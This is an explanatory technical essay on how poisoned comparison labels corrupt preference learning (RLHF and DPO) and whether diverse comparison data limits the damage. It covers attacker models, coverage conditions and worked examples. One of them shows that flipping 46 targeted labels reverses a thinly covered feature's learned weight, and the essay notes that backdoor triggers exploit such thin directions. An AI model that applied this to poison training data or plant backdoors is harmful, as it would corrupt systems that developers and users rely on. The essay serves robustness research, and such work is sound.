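# Does Diverse Comparison Data Protect Preference Learning from Poisoned Labels?

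## How comparisons train a model, and what poisoning them means

Preference learning trains an AI system on judgements about which of two outputs is better. Language-model developers rely on it because people can usually compare two answers more easily than they can score one on an absolute scale. Each comparison consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the preferred one. In robotics and game playing, the comparison is between two trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions. Much of the theoretical work covers this more general case.

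Somebody who controls a small share of the labels can deliberately make them wrong to push the trained model towards answers that honest judges would have rejected. Researchers call this data poisoning. The damage depends partly on the training method and partly on the honest comparisons around the bad ones. Honest comparisons that vary in many ways may limit how far the bad labels move the model, but if they are all similar, some aspects of its behaviour may depend on very few labels. This is plausible, but testing it requires specifying exactly how training uses the labels and what the attacker is allowed to do to them.

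### From comparisons to a policy

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives every response a numerical reward. They then train the language model to produce responses with a high reward. The finished system's rule for choosing responses is called its policy.

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine responses gave 36. The reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. In the second stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the language model to increase the reward of its responses, minus a penalty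 for drifting from its version before that stage. Without the penalty, the language model tends to over-optimise, producing responses that the reward model scores highly but people do not.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model, which they set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Their method, DPO, begins from the second stage of RLHF. Suppose a developer maximises expected reward minus β times the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) from a reference model. The best policy then has an exact formula. It gives response y to prompt s the probability

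π(y|s) = π_ref(y|s) · exp(r(s, y)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(s, y) = β log[π(y|s)/π_ref(y|s)] + β log Z(s).

Z(s) is a sum over every possible response, which is too many to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The label model below uses only that difference, so DPO replaces the reward with the log-ratio and trains the language model directly to predict the labels.

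Both routes are in current use. *WildTrace* (2026) describes modern recipes as typically combining supervised fine-tuning (imitation of good example responses), DPO and reinforcement learning. The labels no longer come only from people. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes building more than 100,000 comparisons to train a small model with DPO, and the pairs for writing tasks were formed from the scores of the team's own reward model. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) records that the model's developers published their comparisons, and anyone who trains on a public set like that takes over its labels, good and bad. A poisoned label can therefore come from a reward model or a public dataset as well as from a dishonest contractor.

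### Why only the difference between responses matters

Both methods need a model of how a label comes about. The usual choice is one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two responses have true rewards r₁ and r₂, then

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%.

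The formula allows for honest disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had been equally hard, that figure would correspond to a reward difference of about 1.6, with each contractor picking the better response 84% of the time. This kind of disagreement differs from poisoning because it averages out as comparisons accumulate, whereas poisoned labels can all favor the same wrong answer.

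To prove anything, theorists also have to restrict the reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that it is linear:

r(s, y) = θ·φ(s, y).

Here φ is a known list of d numbers that describes the prompt and response (the feature vector), and θ is an unknown list of d weights. In a language model, φ would be the values the network computes just before its last layer. Zhu and colleagues hold φ fixed, but they point out that InstructGPT's developers allowed φ to change while the reward model trained. A theorem about linear rewards therefore applies to a large model only if its features are fixed, and is an analogy, possibly a good one, if all the network's layers are still learning.

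Linearity simplifies the label model a great deal. Since θ·φ₁ − θ·φ₂ = θ·(φ₁ − φ₂), one can write x = φ₁ − φ₂ for the feature difference and get

P(first preferred) = σ(θ·x).

Let the label o be +1 if the judge preferred the first response and −1 otherwise. Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood means choosing the θ that maximises the sum of log σ(o θ·x) over all comparisons. The two feature vectors enter this sum only through x. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* that this is ordinary logistic regression, the textbook method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with x as the input.

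Any feature with the same value in both responses becomes zero in x. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which one response has features (1, 1) and the other (1, 0), so x = (0, 1). Labels for that pair carry no information about the first weight, no matter how many people judge it.

DPO also reduces to logistic regression on a feature difference if the policy and the reference model are both log-linear. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies such policies, which choose a response with probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ), where ψ is a feature vector and θ its weights. If the reference model has the same form with weights θ_ref, the normalising constants cancel again, and DPO's predicted probability becomes σ(β(θ − θ_ref)·x), where x is now the difference in ψ. A real language model has this form at best for one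 token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so the linear theory again suggests how DPO will behave in practice but doesn't guarantee it.

### What the attacker may change

The poisoned share, ε, is the fraction of comparisons that an attacker may alter. With 100,000 comparisons and ε = 1%, the attacker can alter up to 1,000 of them.

Attackers differ in how much of a comparison they can change. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes label corruption, in which only the labels change, from sample corruption, in which the features change as well. A bribed contractor who must judge whatever pairs arrive can change only the labels, but someone who writes the responses, or who edits a dataset before others download it, can change both the labels and the features.

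The likelihood above contains o and x only as a product, so flipping a label has the same effect as replacing x with −x. Label corruption therefore lets the attacker only reverse evidence in directions the data already contain. With sample corruption, the attacker can add evidence anywhere the feature bounds allow, including in directions that no honest comparison covers. The learner then also has to work out from tampered data which directions the honest comparisons covered.

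Attackers also differ in what they know. In the contamination model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964, each data point comes from the honest distribution with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from a distribution the attacker chooses without seeing the sample. The attacker can add bad points but not remove good ones. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) defines a more demanding model, strong contamination, in which the attacker inspects the honest sample and then replaces any ε share of it with arbitrary data. Such an attacker can pick out the most informative comparisons and reverse them.

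These names are not reliable in this literature, and the meaning of "Huber" in a given paper is clear only from its definition. Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2024) say in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that they use the standard Huber model, but they define an attacker who inspects the dataset and modifies up to εN of its N entries. That is strong contamination, which is the name Nika and colleagues use for the same attacker in their multi-agent paper.

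*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that an attacker who sees the sample is no more powerful than one who commits in advance to the same kind of corruption, provided the learner can collect polynomially more data. The learner defends itself by gathering a larger dataset and training on a random subset of it. When the attacker can only flip binary labels, the paper's general bound allows the dataset to grow to about the fourth power of its original size, which would turn a thousand comparisons into about a trillion. The theorem is therefore informative about the error that remains with unlimited data, but much less so about datasets of realistic size. It also does not make Huber's attacker as powerful as the strong one, which can remove honest points.

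### The error that more data does not remove

A wrong estimate of θ does harm only through the policy it produces. The usual measure of that harm is the suboptimality gap, which is the value of a target policy minus the value of the learned policy. A policy's value is the average true reward it collects. The target is often the best possible policy, but it can be any policy we want to match.

For linear rewards, a short argument connects the two kinds of error. Let θ* be the true weights, θ̂ the estimate, and v the target policy's average feature vector minus the learned policy's. The gap in true reward between the two policies is θ*·v. If the learned policy is the best one according to θ̂, then θ̂·v cannot be positive, so the gap is at most (θ* − θ̂)·v. Only the part of the estimation error that lies along v affects this bound, and v itself depends partly on how errors in the estimated reward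 have changed the learned policy.

Choosing the policy that is best under the fitted reward can fail even without an attacker. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible actions in which that policy's expected gap stays at least 0.1, however many honest comparisons the learner collects. They analyse a remedy called pessimism, which means choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable reward still consistent with the data. If the comparisons cover the target policy adequately, the pessimistic policy's gap shrinks in proportion to √(d/N), so it approaches zero as the learner collects more honest comparisons.

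With poisoned data, the error does not vanish as the dataset grows. In the simplest case, the model has a single weight whose true value is θ = 1, and all comparisons have x = 1. Honest judges prefer the first response 73.1% of the time. An attacker with ε = 1% flips labels that favour the first response, which lowers the rate to 72.1%. A learner who trusts that rate infers θ = 0.95. With 1,000 comparisons, chance alone puts an error of about 0.07 on the estimate, so the 0.05 error from poisoning is hard to detect. With a million comparisons, the chance error falls to about 0.002, but the error from poisoning stays at 0.05 because the attacker now flips 10,000 labels instead of ten.

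A more sophisticated method would not help in this example. Honest judges would produce a rate of 72.1% if θ were 0.95, so the learner cannot tell that case from the poisoned one. The true rate might be one point above or below the observed rate, so the observed rate is the safest guess.

Error bounds under contamination accordingly tend to be sums of two terms. Kamath describes the pattern for the problem of estimating an average, where the first term is the usual sampling error and the second is what he calls the "cost of contamination". For preference learning one can write it loosely as

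gap ≤ A/√N + B(ε),

where A gathers up constants such as the dimension d. Mandal and colleagues give this form for most of their results, then assume that N is large enough for the second term to dominate and report that term alone.

The floor exists because ε is a fixed share of the labels. If the attacker instead controlled a fixed number, say 500, collecting more honest data would shrink ε and the second term with it. A fixed share is the right assumption when bad labels grow in proportion to good ones, as when one contractor in a hundred is dishonest or every new batch comes from the same tainted source. It is too pessimistic for a developer who can keep adding comparisons from a source the attacker cannot reach.

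In the one-weight example, every x was the same, so the comparisons had no diversity. Real feature differences point in many directions, densely in some and sparsely in others. The question is how their spread affects the second term at a fixed ε. A poor spread might only multiply the term by a constant, or it might change the power of ε in it, which would be far more serious. When ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, which is ten times larger, and this ratio grows without limit as the poisoned share shrinks.

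## What counts as diverse comparison data

A single matrix records how much the comparisons vary and in which directions. To build it, multiply each feature difference x by its own transpose, which gives a d × d grid of products, and average the grids over the dataset. The result is the difference covariance,

Σ = average of x xᵀ.

### Evidence in each direction

Suppose a reward model has two features, how detailed a response is and how polite it is, and the dataset holds ten comparisons. In nine of them one response is both more detailed and more polite than the other, so x = (1, 1). In the tenth, one response is more detailed but less polite, so x = (1, −1). With a semicolon between rows,

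Σ = 0.9 × [1, 1; 1, 1] + 0.1 × [1, −1; −1, 1] = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1].

Both features differ in every comparison, so the diagonal entries are as large as they would be in a perfectly balanced dataset. The problem is the off-diagonal entry of 0.8, which reflects how often the two features change together.

For any direction w of length 1, the number wᵀΣw is the average of (w·x)², so it measures how much the paired responses differ along w. Its largest and smallest values are eigenvalues of Σ, reached along the corresponding eigenvectors. In the example, the eigenvalue is 1.8 along (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1), so the data contain nine times as much evidence about whether judges like detail and politeness together as about how they weigh one against the other.

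"Evidence" here means Fisher information, which measures how much a dataset reveals about unknown weights. For the linear Bradley–Terry model, it is the average of p(1 − p) x xᵀ, where p is the probability that the judge prefers the first response. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses this matrix to choose comparisons for training reward models. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.05 when the better response wins 95% of the time, so obvious comparisons contribute little. With 1,000 nearly even comparisons in the proportions above, the standard error of the estimated weights is about 0.05 along (1, 1) and 0.14 along (1, −1).

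The plain Σ omits that factor, but it can be computed without estimating θ. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) notes this advantage for designing questionnaires. Σ also doesn't depend on the labels, because flipping a label only changes x to −x, and xxᵀ = (−x)(−x)ᵀ. A developer can therefore compute Σ before anyone has judged a pair, and an attacker who changes only labels cannot alter it.

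An attacker who changes features can inflate the eigenvalues of Σ. If every feature vector has length at most 1, then x has length at most 2, and poisoning a share ε of the comparisons can add up to 4ε to an eigenvalue. At ε = 1%, a measured eigenvalue of 0.04 could come entirely from the poisoned comparisons. Mandal and colleagues guard against this by setting aside a third of the comparisons to estimate Σ with a method that tolerates corruption.

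### Covering every direction

The strictest definition of diversity is uniform coverage, which requires

wᵀΣw ≥ ξ for every direction w of length 1,

for some ξ above zero. In other words, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ must be at least ξ. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition for learners that observe rewards directly, using the covariance of the features themselves. Mandal and colleagues apply it to feature differences and multiply ξ by L, an upper limit on the length of a trajectory's feature vector. With L = 1, the ten comparisons above have ξ = 0.2.

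Without the tenth comparison, the eigenvalues would be 2 and 0, and uniform coverage would fail. The learner could then add any amount to the weight on detail, subtract the same amount from the weight on politeness, and predict every label as well as before. Uniform coverage also fails if any feature depends only on the prompt, but dropping such a feature does no harm, since it cannot affect which response to a given prompt is better.

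Even the best dataset covers each direction more thinly as the number of features, d, grows. Zhang and colleagues observe that ξ is at most 1/d when feature vectors have length at most 1. The d eigenvalues of a feature covariance add up to the average squared length of the feature vectors, which is at most 1, so the smallest eigenvalue is at most 1/d. The difference between two feature vectors can have squared length up to 4, which raises the limit to 4/d for differences.

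If a language model's last layer has 4,096 values, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is below 0.001, however carefully the developer chooses the pairs. A poisoned share of 1% is more than ten times that eigenvalue, and Zhang and colleagues note that their error bound becomes vacuous once ε exceeds ξ. The 0.001 limit is optimistic, because the eigenvalue gets close to it only if coverage is perfectly even and every pair is as different as the features allow.

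A value of ξ means little unless we know the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by ten multiplies ξ by a hundred without adding any information, since the weights shrink to compensate. The theorems therefore assume a maximum length for the feature vectors.

### Covering what the target policy uses

A learner may not need evidence about every direction. If the target policy's responses differ from the alternatives only in that detail and politeness increase together, the trade-off between the two features doesn't affect the policy's value. Partial coverage requires evidence only about the directions relevant to the target policy. Theorists have measured partial coverage in two main ways.

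The relative condition number compares the target's variation with the data's, direction by direction:

α = the largest value, over all w, of (wᵀ Σ_target w) / (wᵀ Σ w).

Mandal and colleagues build Σ_target by comparing the target policy's responses with responses from one of the policies that generated the data. Zhang and colleagues count 0/0 as 0, so directions that neither the target nor the data use do not raise α. In the example, α is 2/1.8, or about 1.1, if the target's comparisons all have x = (1, 1), and 2/0.2, or 10, if they all have x = (1, −1). Removing the tenth comparison would lower α to 1 in the first case and make it infinite in the second.

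The generalized coverage ratio comes from Gabbianelli and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs*, who studied learning from direct rewards. It uses the target policy's average feature vector, m. In Mandal and colleagues' version for comparisons,

ν = mᵀ S⁻² m, where S = average of (φ₁ + φ₂)(φ₁ + φ₂)ᵀ.

The matrix S comes from the sum of the two responses' features, although Mandal and colleagues call it the average feature covariance. ν is the sum of the terms mᵢ²/λᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of S and the mᵢ are the components of m along the corresponding eigenvectors. With m = (0.5, 0.1) and eigenvalues 1 and 0.1 along the two features, ν is 1.25. Reducing the second eigenvalue to 0.01 raises ν to about 100. If that eigenvalue falls to zero, ν is infinite, because m then has a component in a direction that the data don't cover. *A Primal-Dual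 Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) explicitly requires m to lie within the span of the directions that the data cover.

Squaring the inverse makes ν very sensitive to directions in which there is little data. Gabbianelli and colleagues also define a version with S⁻¹, which gives a tighter bound, but their algorithm can use it only if the data's covariance is known in advance.

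Mandal and colleagues write that the assumptions behind α and ν are "not directly comparable". For example, multiplying all features by ten leaves α unchanged but divides ν by a hundred. The two also summarise the target differently, since α depends on how much its features vary and ν on their average. A target that is unusually formal half the time and unusually casual the other half may have an average formality of zero. In that case, ν can be finite without any coverage of formality, but α is infinite if the data never vary in it. The opposite can also happen, because α uses the differences between the two responses' features and ν uses their sums. If the two responses in every pair have exactly opposite features, all the sums are zero and ν is infinite for any target with a nonzero average, while α can be as low as 1.

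### Why covering the visited features is not enough

In ordinary reinforcement learning from recorded data, the learner sees a reward for each action, so data that cover the right situations and actions are enough. In their multi-agent paper, Nika and colleagues require coverage by two covariances when the data are comparisons. The covariance of visited features determines how well the learner can predict what follows an action, and the difference covariance determines how well it can estimate the rewards.

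α can be infinite even when ν is small. Suppose a robot takes two steps and can be careful or fast at each. Each step has one feature, which is 1 if the robot is careful and 0 if it is fast. Every comparison is between "careful, then fast", with features (1, 0), and "fast, then careful", with features (0, 1). The robot has tried both kinds of behaviour at both steps, and the covariance of visited features has eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5. But every feature difference is (1, −1), so Σ has eigenvalues of 2 and 0. We can learn from the labels at which step care matters more, but not whether care is worth having. For a target policy that is careful at both steps, α is therefore infinite, although ν is only 0.5. This is why Mandal and colleagues' guarantee based on ν also assumes that α is finite.

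*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2023) proves that this difficulty is general. It defines per-step coverage as the largest ratio between how often the target policy takes an action in a situation and how often the data contain it at that step. For any ratio C above 1 and at least two steps, there are problems where every learner has a gap of at least the order of C − 1 or 1, whichever is smaller, no matter how many comparisons it collects. This holds even if the true reward is a sum of separate rewards for each step. The relevant ratio is for whole trajectories, and it can be as large as C to the power of the number of steps, which is 1,024 for C = 2 and ten steps. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that learning from recorded comparisons is strictly harder than learning from recorded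 rewards.

When a language model writes the next word, the new situation is the old text plus that word, so the result of each action is already known. Zhan and colleagues' bounds include the term for visited situations and actions only when these transitions are unknown, so for a language model that answers a single prompt, only coverage of differences matters.

Games with several agents require wider coverage. The goal is to find a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Checking for one requires knowing what each agent would get by deviating. Nika and colleagues therefore assume unilateral coverage, meaning that the data cover the equilibrium and every policy combination in which a single agent departs from it. In every direction, the data's difference covariance must be at least C_R times that of each of these combinations,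 for some C_R above zero. This keeps α at or below 1/C_R for all of them. A similar condition applies to the visited features.

Data that cover only the equilibrium do not support any guarantee. Unilateral coverage also includes every combination in which exactly one agent deviates from the equilibrium, but this is still much less than full coverage. If three agents each choose once among ten actions, unilateral coverage requires the equilibrium and 27 deviations, out of 1,000 possible combinations.

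### Which kinds of variety raise coverage

People who call a dataset diverse often mean that it covers many topics or draws on many annotators. The ten comparisons on detail and politeness show that adding topics or annotators may do little.

| Change to the ten comparisons | Eigenvalues of Σ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 and 0.2 |
| New topics, with the same differences within pairs | 1.8 and 0.2 |
| Five annotators for each pair instead of one | 1.8 and 0.2 |
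| A hundred copies of every pair | 1.8 and 0.2 |
| Same topics, with four of the (1, 1) pairs replaced by (1, −1) pairs | 1 and 1 |

The topic cancels out of the feature difference between two responses because both answer the same prompt. Ten thousand questions on law, medicine and cooking, each with one long answer and one short one, can therefore yield feature differences in a single direction. New topics do produce new directions if a feature combines topic and style, such as politeness in medical answers, and a language model may well have features of this kind. But only comparisons on such a feature's own topic provide evidence about it, so the dimension limit applies again.

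How much topics matter depends on whether people's preferences differ between them. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) finds that preferences vary considerably across topics, but that a small common set still describes them well within topics and across whole datasets. This suggests that a developer who wants better coverage should first vary how paired responses differ, then add topics.

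More annotators help average out honest disagreement, and dividing the work among more people gives each dishonest annotator a smaller share of the labels. But a new annotator who judges old pairs adds no new x. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) makes this distinction explicit by giving each rater a personal set of weights on features that all raters share. In its experiments, a user could replace the generic reward model with a personal one by ranking only 30 examples. Those 30 have to cover the directions in which that user is unusual, and a single false label among them poisons 3.3% of the labels.

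Copying every pair changes neither Σ nor ε. Copying only selected pairs can increase an eigenvalue, but a larger eigenvalue is valuable only if it comes from separate judgements. Replacing the single (1, −1) comparison with nine copies of it would make both eigenvalues equal to 1, which looks like perfect coverage, yet all the learner's information about the trade-off would still come from one judgement. If an attacker had flipped that label, the copying would raise the poisoned share from 10% to 50%.

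### Measuring and designing coverage in real datasets

Measuring Σ for a language-model dataset requires choosing features. A natural choice is to take them from a fixed reward model, although Σ then describes only that model.

Zhan and colleagues define coverage without a feature list. For each candidate reward function, they divide its average error on comparisons between the target and a reference policy by its typical error on the comparisons in the data. The largest such ratio measures the lack of coverage. For linear rewards, this measure works much like α. If any reward function is possible, the measure becomes the square root of the largest ratio between the target's and the data's probabilities for a whole response. Neural networks fall between these two cases, and a more flexible network needs more diverse data.

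Some researchers study the differences within real pairs. *DCRM* (2025) classifies how the preferred response differs from the rejected one, such as by being more helpful or less truthful. It then compares the trained model's outputs with the original model's on AlpacaEval, a set of test instructions. The changes in outputs are distributed similarly to the differences in the training pairs, as one would expect if those differences determine what a model learns. It also proposes a way of pairing responses that, in most settings, raises the proportion of desirable differences. That may suit a target policy that uses only the features involved in those differences, but it leaves less evidence about other features and so tends to lower ξ. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) applies principal component analysis, which finds the eigenvectors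 of a covariance matrix, to preference data.

Other researchers choose the comparisons so as to make the matrix better, using a branch of statistics called optimal experimental design. Its classic criteria summarise the eigenvalues of the Fisher information in different ways:

- D-optimal designs maximise their product.
- A-optimal designs minimise the sum of their reciprocals.
- E-optimal designs maximise the smallest one.

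*Reviving The Classics* applies such criteria to the last layer of a reward model, and *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) uses the Fisher information to choose the questions it asks a user. The choice of criterion matters for poisoning because a D-optimal search considers only the product of the eigenvalues. It rates a dataset with eigenvalues 4 and 0.25 the same as one with eigenvalues 1 and 1, although ξ is four times smaller in the first. The E-optimal criterion, which maximizes the smallest eigenvalue, is the closest to uniform coverage. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility* describes a positive smallest eigenvalue of the unweighted matrix as the analogue of uniform coverage.

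Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, come closer to partial coverage. They select comparisons for language models to judge, alongside a smaller set of trusted human labels. Their criterion weights each direction of feature space by how much an error there would change the policy. Roughly, it sums a ratio over all directions, while α is the largest ratio of this kind. Gabbianelli and colleagues show that, without the weights, such a sum is between 1 and d times the largest ratio.

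The method also accounts for labels that are systematically wrong. Du and colleagues assume that a judge's log-odds of preferring the first response are θ·x + a·W, where θ·x reflects human preferences and a·W the judge's bias. If W tends to change with x, the learner cannot easily separate the two, and the comparison provides less information about human preferences than Σ indicates. The method subtracts this lost information before choosing comparisons.

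Du and colleagues tested this design on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, using 17 judges, 15 labelling budgets and 15 random splits of the data. Compared with a matched design that ignored the lost information, it predicted held-out human preferences better and reduced the average policy regret, an estimate of the harm done by errors in the learned reward, by 29.1%. However, the learner has to estimate W from earlier data, and errors in that estimate can make the simpler design better.

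Du and colleagues also identify a risk in selecting comparisons rather than sampling them at random. A judge may favour long answers too much in some comparisons and too little in others, so that the errors cancel in a random sample. If a selection rule draws mostly on the first group, the errors no longer cancel, and the learned reward moves away from human preferences. These judges are biased but not malicious. However, poisoned labels also depart from honest preferences, and selection could concentrate them in the same way.

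## Why a thinly covered direction is easy to corrupt

An attacker who poisons a share ε of all comparisons can concentrate the false labels on one direction of feature space. If only a share p of the comparisons carry evidence about that direction, the attacker can falsify a share ε/p of that evidence. With ε = 1% and p = 4%, a quarter of the relevant labels are false. On this argument, diverse data help because they leave no direction with a small p.

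The attacker must be able to choose which comparisons to corrupt. A dishonest contractor who receives a random 1% of the pairs also receives about 1% of the pairs in any thin direction, so the share they can corrupt there stays near 1%. But someone who edits a public dataset can search it for the pairs in a thin direction. The extreme case of a thin direction is a backdoor trigger, a rare phrase that an attacker ties to bad behaviour, because honest comparisons hardly ever contain it.

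### When the labels stop carrying information

Take a feature with true weight w, and comparisons in which the two responses differ by one unit of that feature and in nothing else. Honest judges prefer the response with more of it at a rate of σ(w). An attacker who controls a share η = ε/p of these labels can lower the rate to σ(w) − η. If the true weight were −w, the honest rate would be 1 − σ(w), and the attacker could raise it to 1 − σ(w) + η. The two cases meet at 50% when

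η = σ(w) − 1/2.

Once the share of corrupted labels reaches this threshold, no method can tell whether judges like or dislike the feature. The threshold is 23% for w = 1 and 45% for w = 3. It approaches one half as the judges approach unanimity, so an attacker who controls half of the labels can make any preference look like an even split. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022) proves a matching result for voters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, no algorithm can recover the true scores once at least half of the voters are malicious.

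A much lower poisoning rate is enough to cancel a weak preference. A weight of 0.2 produces a 55% win rate, and an effective poisoning rate of 5% is enough to reduce that to 50%. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) notes that attacks on rankings often target pairs with a win rate close to one half.

### An example with 10,000 comparisons

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons and two features, and the two responses in each comparison differ by one unit in only one feature. The second feature has a true weight of 1, so the response with more of it wins 73.1% of the comparisons where the responses differ in that feature.

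If only 100 comparisons test the second feature, the response with more of that feature wins about 73 of them. An attacker who flips 46 of those wins leaves it with 27, and the fitted weight becomes −1 instead of 1. The fitted preference is then as strong as the real one but in the opposite direction, and the attacker has changed only 0.46% of the data. If the attacker had flipped 46 labels at random, fewer than one, on average, would have involved the second feature.

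If 5,000 comparisons test the feature, an attacker who flips 100 labels, more than twice as many, lowers the win rate only from 73.1% to 71.1% and the fitted weight from 1.0 to about 0.9.

| Comparisons that test the second feature | Fitted weight after 46 flips | Flips that bring the weight to 0 | Those flips as a share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.0 | 23 | 0.23% |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 231 | 2.3% |
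| 5,000 | 0.95 | 1,155 | 11.6% |

Balancing the dataset shifts comparisons from the first feature to the second, which makes the first easier to attack. The first feature now has 5,000 comparisons instead of 9,900, so if its true weight is also 1, 46 flips move its estimated weight by 0.05 instead of 0.02. That increase is small compared with the reduction in damage to the second feature, from 2.0 to 0.05.

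### A loss that grows with the number of directions

An even split is the best defence against an attacker who targets the direction with the fewest comparisons, because any uneven split leaves some direction with less than the average share. But with d directions the average share is only 1/d of the comparisons, so even a balanced dataset lets the attacker reach an effective corruption rate of dε in one direction.

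Zhang and colleagues turned this into a theorem about learning from recorded rewards. In linear decision problems with d features and H steps, no algorithm can guarantee a suboptimality gap smaller than the order of

dHε.

The bound holds even if the attacker changes only the rewards and knows only the distribution of the data, not the actual sample. It also holds if the learner decides in advance, without knowing the rewards, how often to observe each situation and action.

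The proof relies on the pigeonhole principle. Each option (a situation paired with an action) has its own feature, so d is the number of options. Here is a one-step version with ten options, 10,000 observations and ε = 1%.

1. Ten options share 10,000 observations, so the learner has at most 1,000 observations of the least-observed one. Call it the rare option.
2. In world A, one other option pays 1 with probability 5% and otherwise 0. Everything else pays nothing, including the rare option.
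3. World B is the same, except that the rare option pays 1 with probability 10%. It is now the best choice.
4. In world B, about 100 observations of the rare option show a reward. The attacker may change 100 observations, and sets all of these to 0.
5. The poisoned data from world B now look exactly like clean data from world A.

A learner who trusts the data picks the 5% option and loses 0.05 per decision in world B, while one who picks the rare option loses 0.05 per decision in world A. A learner who tosses a coin to choose between them loses 0.025 on average in both worlds, and every strategy loses at least that much in one of the two. In general, this smallest possible worst-case loss is dε/4.

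The rare option may by chance have yielded a reward more often than the attacker can hide. Zhang and colleagues account for this and show that the attack still succeeds with probability at least one quarter, which changes only the constant in the bound. Collecting more data does not help, because the attacker's budget grows with the dataset. The factor H appears because their full construction places the rewarding options at the end of a branching path. The agent reaches the end within about half of the H steps and then collects the same reward at every remaining step.

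### Why estimating an average is easier

This dependence on d surprised people who knew the statistics of contaminated data, where the standard problem is to estimate an average. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) gives the best possible error for the mean of a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. It is of the order of

ε + √(d/N).

The number of dimensions affects only the second term, which more data can shrink. The attacker also causes some error that more data cannot remove, but this error does not grow with the number of dimensions. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) points out that algorithms for Huber's model cannot reduce the error below the order of the poisoned share.

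The difference is how much information each data point contains. When we estimate the average of many lists of d numbers, each data point includes all d numbers, so the attacker controls a share ε of the evidence about each number and cannot increase that share by targeting one. In Zhang and colleagues' construction, each observation concerns only one option. The learner therefore has to solve d separate estimation problems with one shared dataset, which they describe as a multi-task learning effect, and the attacker can concentrate all the corrupted observations on one of those problems.

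Results for averages also depend on assumptions about the clean data. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024), the first efficient methods with an error independent of dimension needed fairly strong assumptions. Roughly, removing any ε share of the clean points must change their mean, and their variance in any direction, very little. Comparisons fail a condition of this kind if they cover some direction so thinly that its p is below ε, because removing an ε share of them can remove all the evidence about that direction.

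### How far the dimension argument reaches

Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible when d is at least 1/ε, because the attacker then controls every observation of the rarest option. A language model whose last layer has 4,096 values would reach that threshold at a poisoned share of 0.024%, or about 25 comparisons in 100,000.

That figure is probably too pessimistic for language models. It applies to the worst possible reward, in which the best choice depends on whichever feature the data cover least. It also requires each observation to belong to a single direction, whereas two responses from a language model usually differ a little in almost all the network's features.

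This second assumption matters a lot when the attacker can change only labels. For example, two datasets can have the same ξ, with every x of length 1 and every eigenvalue of Σ equal to 1/d. In the first, each comparison tests a single feature. In the second, the feature differences point evenly in every direction, so a typical comparison has a component of only about 1/√d along any direction the attacker chooses, and each flipped label moves the estimate correspondingly less. For small reward differences and an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit, the worst error is of order dε in the first dataset and √d·ε in the second, ignoring a logarithmic factor. With 100 features, the second error is up to ten times smaller.

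An attacker who can also rewrite responses may undo this advantage by adding comparisons that point directly along the chosen direction, unless the learner detects and removes them.

### Where uniform-coverage bounds stop

When the two options in each comparison differ in only one feature, by one unit, Σ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the shares of the data devoted to each feature. Its smallest eigenvalue, ξ, is then the smallest share, p. The highest effective rate an attacker can reach is ε/ξ, and the same ratio appears in the error bounds that assume uniform coverage.

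These bounds therefore become vacuous once ε exceeds ξ. When ε/ξ reaches 1, the error term is already as large as the worst possible loss for any policy. A better proof would not restore the guarantee in general because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the attacker can now corrupt all the data along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, so the observed rewards in that direction can be arbitrarily far from the true ones.

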